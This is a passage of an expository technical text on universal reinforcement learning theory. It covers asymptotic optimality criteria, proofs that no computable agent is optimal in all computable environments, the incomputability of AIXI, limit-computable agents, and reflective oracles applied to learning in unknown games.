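Under geometric discounting, deterministic agents fail for every ε below 1/2, by the reasoning behind Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose a deterministic agent in μ plays runs of m − 1 "downs" infinitely often but runs of m "downs" only finitely often. Another environment is like μ except that, after the agent's last run of m, playing m "downs" in a row gives reward 1 for ever from the mth "down". In that environment the agent's gap is at least 1/2 every time it stops after m − 1. If ε is below 1/2,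 the agent must therefore play runs of every length infinitely often. But then its gap in μ just before a run of m is at least (1 − γ^m)/2, which approaches 1/2 as m grows and so eventually exceeds ε.

AIQI's main condition, called a grain of truth, is that each predictor's class contains the true probabilities of the returns. These probabilities depend on AIQI's own future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the condition is circular. One way to satisfy it is to use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle answers randomly where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that such oracles let algorithms predict their own behaviour, which would normally be impossible. Inq doesn't need this condition,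 because it has beliefs only about its environment.

AIQI also depends more on its history. Suppose it takes over from another agent in an environment with episodes of H steps and a reward only at the end of each episode. Taking action 1 at every step gives a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating gives 0, and starting with any other action gives a small reward δ. If the other agent, having started with action 1, repeated it to the end with probability only δ/2, AIQI learns that starting with action 1 is worth less than δ and avoids it. Kim and Lee use this example to prove that AIQI is not self-optimising, even up to ε.

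Their theorem does not cover growing horizons. They extend it to discount functions whose weights eventually shrink by at least a fixed factor at each step. This condition excludes some bounded horizons that Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows, such as the one given by the weights 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and so on, where every other weight equals the one before.

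## Why no computable agent meets any of the criteria

The agents that meet the criteria in every computable environment are not themselves computable, because for each computable agent there is a computable environment in which it does badly at every step. For deterministic agents, this result is the second part of the theorem whose other two parts concern what an agent loses by exploring.

### An environment that contradicts the agent

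Let π be a computable deterministic policy. Lattimore and Hutter define an environment that runs π's program on the history so far to compute π's next action. It gives reward 0 for that action and reward 1 for any other. Since π is computable, so is the environment.

An agent that always takes an action other than the one π would choose gets reward 1 at every step, so the best achievable value is 1 after any history. The agent that follows π always gets 0. The gap between its value and the best achievable value is therefore 1 at every step, the largest possible, so it fails all three criteria.

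An agent might pull each of two levers fifty times, then stay with the one that has given more reward. In an environment where only the lever the agent doesn't pull would pay at each step, both totals are 0 after these hundred pulls, so the agent uses its tie-breaking rule to pick a lever. From then on, the other lever would pay 1 at every step.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent weights future rewards, so it holds for every discount function, computable or not. It does not work for incomputable agents, because an environment that depends on predicting such an agent's next action is normally incomputable too, and so lies outside the class considered.

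The environment's program is the agent's program plus a few lines. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that the result would matter if the world were adversarial, but that in general it does not seem to be. They see one exception, when the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could then enter an arms race of ever greater complexity.

### Agents that toss coins

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent with a source of random bits could meet the weak criterion, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues state that "a simple modification" of the proof rules out computable randomising agents under the strong criterion, but do not give the modification. The argument below comes directly from the definitions and covers all three criteria.

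Suppose the agent runs a program that uses random bits and, after any history, eventually chooses some action with probability 1. Another program can then calculate the agent's action probabilities to any desired accuracy. It tries every sequence of the first n random bits, records the action that each leads to, and increases n until the sequences that have not led to an action have a total probability below the allowed error, such as 0.01.

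Suppose the agent has two actions, "up" and "down". At every step, the environment estimates the agent's probability of taking "up" to within 0.01. If the estimate is at most 1/2, it gives reward 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". Otherwise it swaps the rewards. Either way, the agent takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51. The agent's value is therefore at most 0.51 after any history, while the best achievable value is 1. The gap is at least 0.49 at every step, so the agent meets none of the three criteria.

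The environment uses an estimate of the agent's action probabilities because no program can always decide from approximations alone whether a number is exactly 1/2. A small error in the estimate is harmless. With ten actions, the environment can reward only the one with the lowest estimated probability, and the gap is then at least 0.89.

Tossing the coins in advance doesn't help either. If the agent reads a fresh set of stored results at each step, then with probability 1 it collects the reward on at most 51% of steps in the long run. Under geometric discounting, its average gap therefore stays at about 0.49 or more.

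A more accurate estimate brings the gap arbitrarily close to 1/2. Therefore, no computable agent can achieve even strong asymptotic ε-optimality in every computable environment if ε is below 1/2. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI has this guarantee for every positive ε under a grain-of-truth condition, so no computable version of it can satisfy that condition in all these environments.

### The steps that no program can carry out

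The weakly optimal agent of 2011 needs random bits and a way to find the first environment on its list that is consistent with the history. A physical device might supply the random bits, but no program can meet the second requirement, because no program can list the computable environments.

Suppose a program could list all deterministic computable environments as ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on. Then there would be a computable environment that, at step n, runs ν_n on the history and returns reward 1 if ν_n would return a reward less than 1/2, and reward 0 otherwise. This environment differs from ν_n at step n for every n, so it is not on the list.

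A program can list all programs, but some of them never return an answer. If the seventh program on the list has run for a billion steps on the present history without returning an answer, the agent doesn't know whether to keep waiting or move on to the eighth.

BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and Inq face the same obstacle in another form, because they need posterior weights, which involve a sum over all environments. Suppose programs with 60% of the total weight have predicted a reward of 1 and the rest are still running. The mixture's probability for this reward could then be anything from 0.6 to 1. Inq's prior weights are also incomputable, because they depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment.

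AIXI isn't computable either, although it meets none of the criteria. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that it isn't computable, using an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 forever after the first departure. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some prior weight w. As with the corridor environment, AIXI's estimate of its own value would go to zero, while by its own beliefs a departure would always have an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore eventually act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

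### Agents that are computable in the limit

Some incomputable quantities are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the quantity. The latest guess will be close to the true value once the program has run for long enough, but there is no general way to tell when that is.

Whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable in this sense. The guess is "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on, so it changes at most once. But while the guess is "no", one can't be sure it is final.

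Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it, so an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable. This is the highest level that ordinary programs can approach. The next level up requires the same kind of guessing by a machine that can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any program halts. They place several agents on this scale:

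| Agent | Exactly optimal choices | Choices within a fixed ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| best policy for a known computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI | at most one level higher | limit-computable |
| BayesExp | at most one level higher | limit-computable |

A program can get within 0.1 of the optimal value in a known environment with γ = 0.9 by planning 29 steps ahead. If the environment is deterministic and has two actions, the program has to compare about 537 million action sequences.

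The columns differ because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the guesses about which is better may keep switching forever, but an agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can settle on either.

Leike and Hutter use this to build a limit-computable agent that meets the weak criterion in all computable stochastic environments. They start with BayesExp and replace its two exact policies with approximations. At step t, the exploitation policy is within 2^(−t) of Bayes-optimal, and the exploration policy has an expected information gain within ε_t/2 of the largest available.

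The proof changes little. The loss of 2^(−t) goes to zero. An exploration phase begins only if some policy has an expected gain above ε_t, so the approximate policy still gains at least ε_t/2. The bound on the number of phases therefore at most doubles, and the share of time spent exploring still goes to zero. The theorem requires the thresholds to meet the same condition as in BayesExp and to be computable.

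The agent is still unusable, because at each step it would have to act before knowing whether its latest guess was final. Any computable rule for when to stop guessing would make the agent computable, and it would then fail in the environment constructed to defeat it.

### Classes that a program can list

These obstacles do not arise if a program can list programs for all the environments in the class, and each listed program always returns an answer. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the 2011 agent is then computable given random bits. Their example is the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

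Such a process is a finite table that gives the next state and the reward for each state and action. With two states, two actions and the rewards 0, 1/2 and 1, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 tables, not counting the choice of starting state. A program can go through all tables in order of size and stop at the first one that fits the history. It always finds one because the true table is among them. Because the table is finite, the program can also calculate its optimal policy, and the calculation can be exact if γ is rational.

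For a deterministic class of this kind, Thompson sampling is easy to do exactly. The nth table gets a prior weight of 1/(n(n+1)). The agent draws a table from the prior, runs it on the history, and draws again if the table's predictions are wrong. The first table that fits is a correct draw from the posterior. If the true table is number 1,000, this takes at most about a million draws on average. A computer with access to random bits can therefore run an agent that meets the in-mean criterion in this class. For the strong criterion, Cohen and colleagues say that Inq would be computable for a finite class, and perhaps for any class whose members a program can recognise.

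The contrary environment for one of these agents lies outside the class because it has to run the agent, and a finite table cannot hold the agent's record of the past, which grows without limit.

Much larger classes can also be listed. One contains all programs, each stopped after t² steps of computation at time t, with a reward of 0 if it has not finished. This class includes the locks under geometric discounting and the prime-or-composite environment. A computable agent with random bits can meet the weak criterion in every environment in the class, but no program in the class can then track that agent's action probabilities.

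### Reflective oracles

In all these cases, the agent needs more computing power than any environment in its class. This is a problem when two learning agents interact, because each is part of the other's environment and they cannot both have more computing power than the other.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, remove this asymmetry. Agents and environments are both programs that may use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T gives output α on input x greater than p?" It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

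Some programs have a chance of never giving an output. If a program outputs α with probability 0.3, outputs β with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers as if α had some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and β had the rest. Every program therefore counts as a complete environment or policy, so listing the programs is enough to list the class.

The random answers are needed because a program can query the oracle about its own output. Suppose a program queries whether it will output α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is "yes" and α if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output α, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always output α. The only consistent oracle answers "yes" with probability 1/2, so the program outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, where a random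 answer is allowed.

The contrary environment fails for the same reason. Suppose it uses the oracle to predict whether the agent will play "up" with probability above 1/2 and rewards the less likely action, and the agent knows this and uses the oracle to choose the better action. If the agent favoured "up", the environment would reward only "down", and the agent would switch. The only consistent outcome is that the agent plays "up" with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer is "yes" with probability 1/2. The two actions are then equally good, so the best achievable value is 1/2 instead of 1, and the agent's gap is 0.

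Moving the environment's threshold from 1/2 to 0.47 would make no difference, because the agent's probability could settle at exactly 0.47. An agent that never consults the oracle lacks this protection, and the environment from the coin-tossing argument still defeats it.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor report and extend this result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also show that an agent with access to a reflective oracle can choose an exactly optimal action. The agent builds a program that outputs "up" with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the values of "up" and "down", then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If "up"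 is worth 0.6 and "down" 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers "yes". If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal.

The class of environments that programs can compute with a reflective oracle contains every computable stochastic environment. Thompson sampling over this class is computable with the oracle if the prior weights are also computable with it and add up to exactly 1. (If they added up to less, a draw might return no environment.) With the limit-computable oracle, the resulting agent is limit-computable and meets the in-mean criterion in all computable environments. The only condition on the discount function is that a program can approximate the remaining weight Γ_t to any accuracy.

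### Learning to play unknown games

The result also covers games with several agents. All players act at the same time, and each receives an observation and a reward, which may depend on everyone's actions. To any one player, the game and the other players together form a single environment. This environment is computable with the oracle if the game and the other players' policies are.

An agent that meets the in-mean criterion in every environment in the class therefore meets it in this one, so the probability that its gap exceeds any fixed ε goes to zero. This means the probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. A policy is an ε-best response if no other policy would gain the player more than ε, given what the others will do. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this convergence in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues restate it with revised proofs. The players do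 not need to know the rules, the number of other players, or even that there are any.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails in every round. The first gets reward 1 if the choices match, and the second gets reward 1 if they differ. Suppose the players care almost only about the next round. If each player's policy is a 0.01-best response to the other's, both must play heads with a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51. They learn to play this way without being told that the equilibrium is to choose heads and tails with equal probability.

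Convergence to best responses does not guarantee a good outcome for the players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, two players who always defect are playing exact best responses to each other.

The 2025 paper also covers repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. In these games, Bayes-optimal players come to play an approximate equilibrium without any extra exploration, provided each player's beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer formulated this condition in 1993. Before the 2025 paper, researchers had found only small classes of strategies that satisfied it, and several had proved that it could not hold under various natural assumptions. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a large class that satisfies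 it.

All these results assume that every player uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for humans, but think it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.
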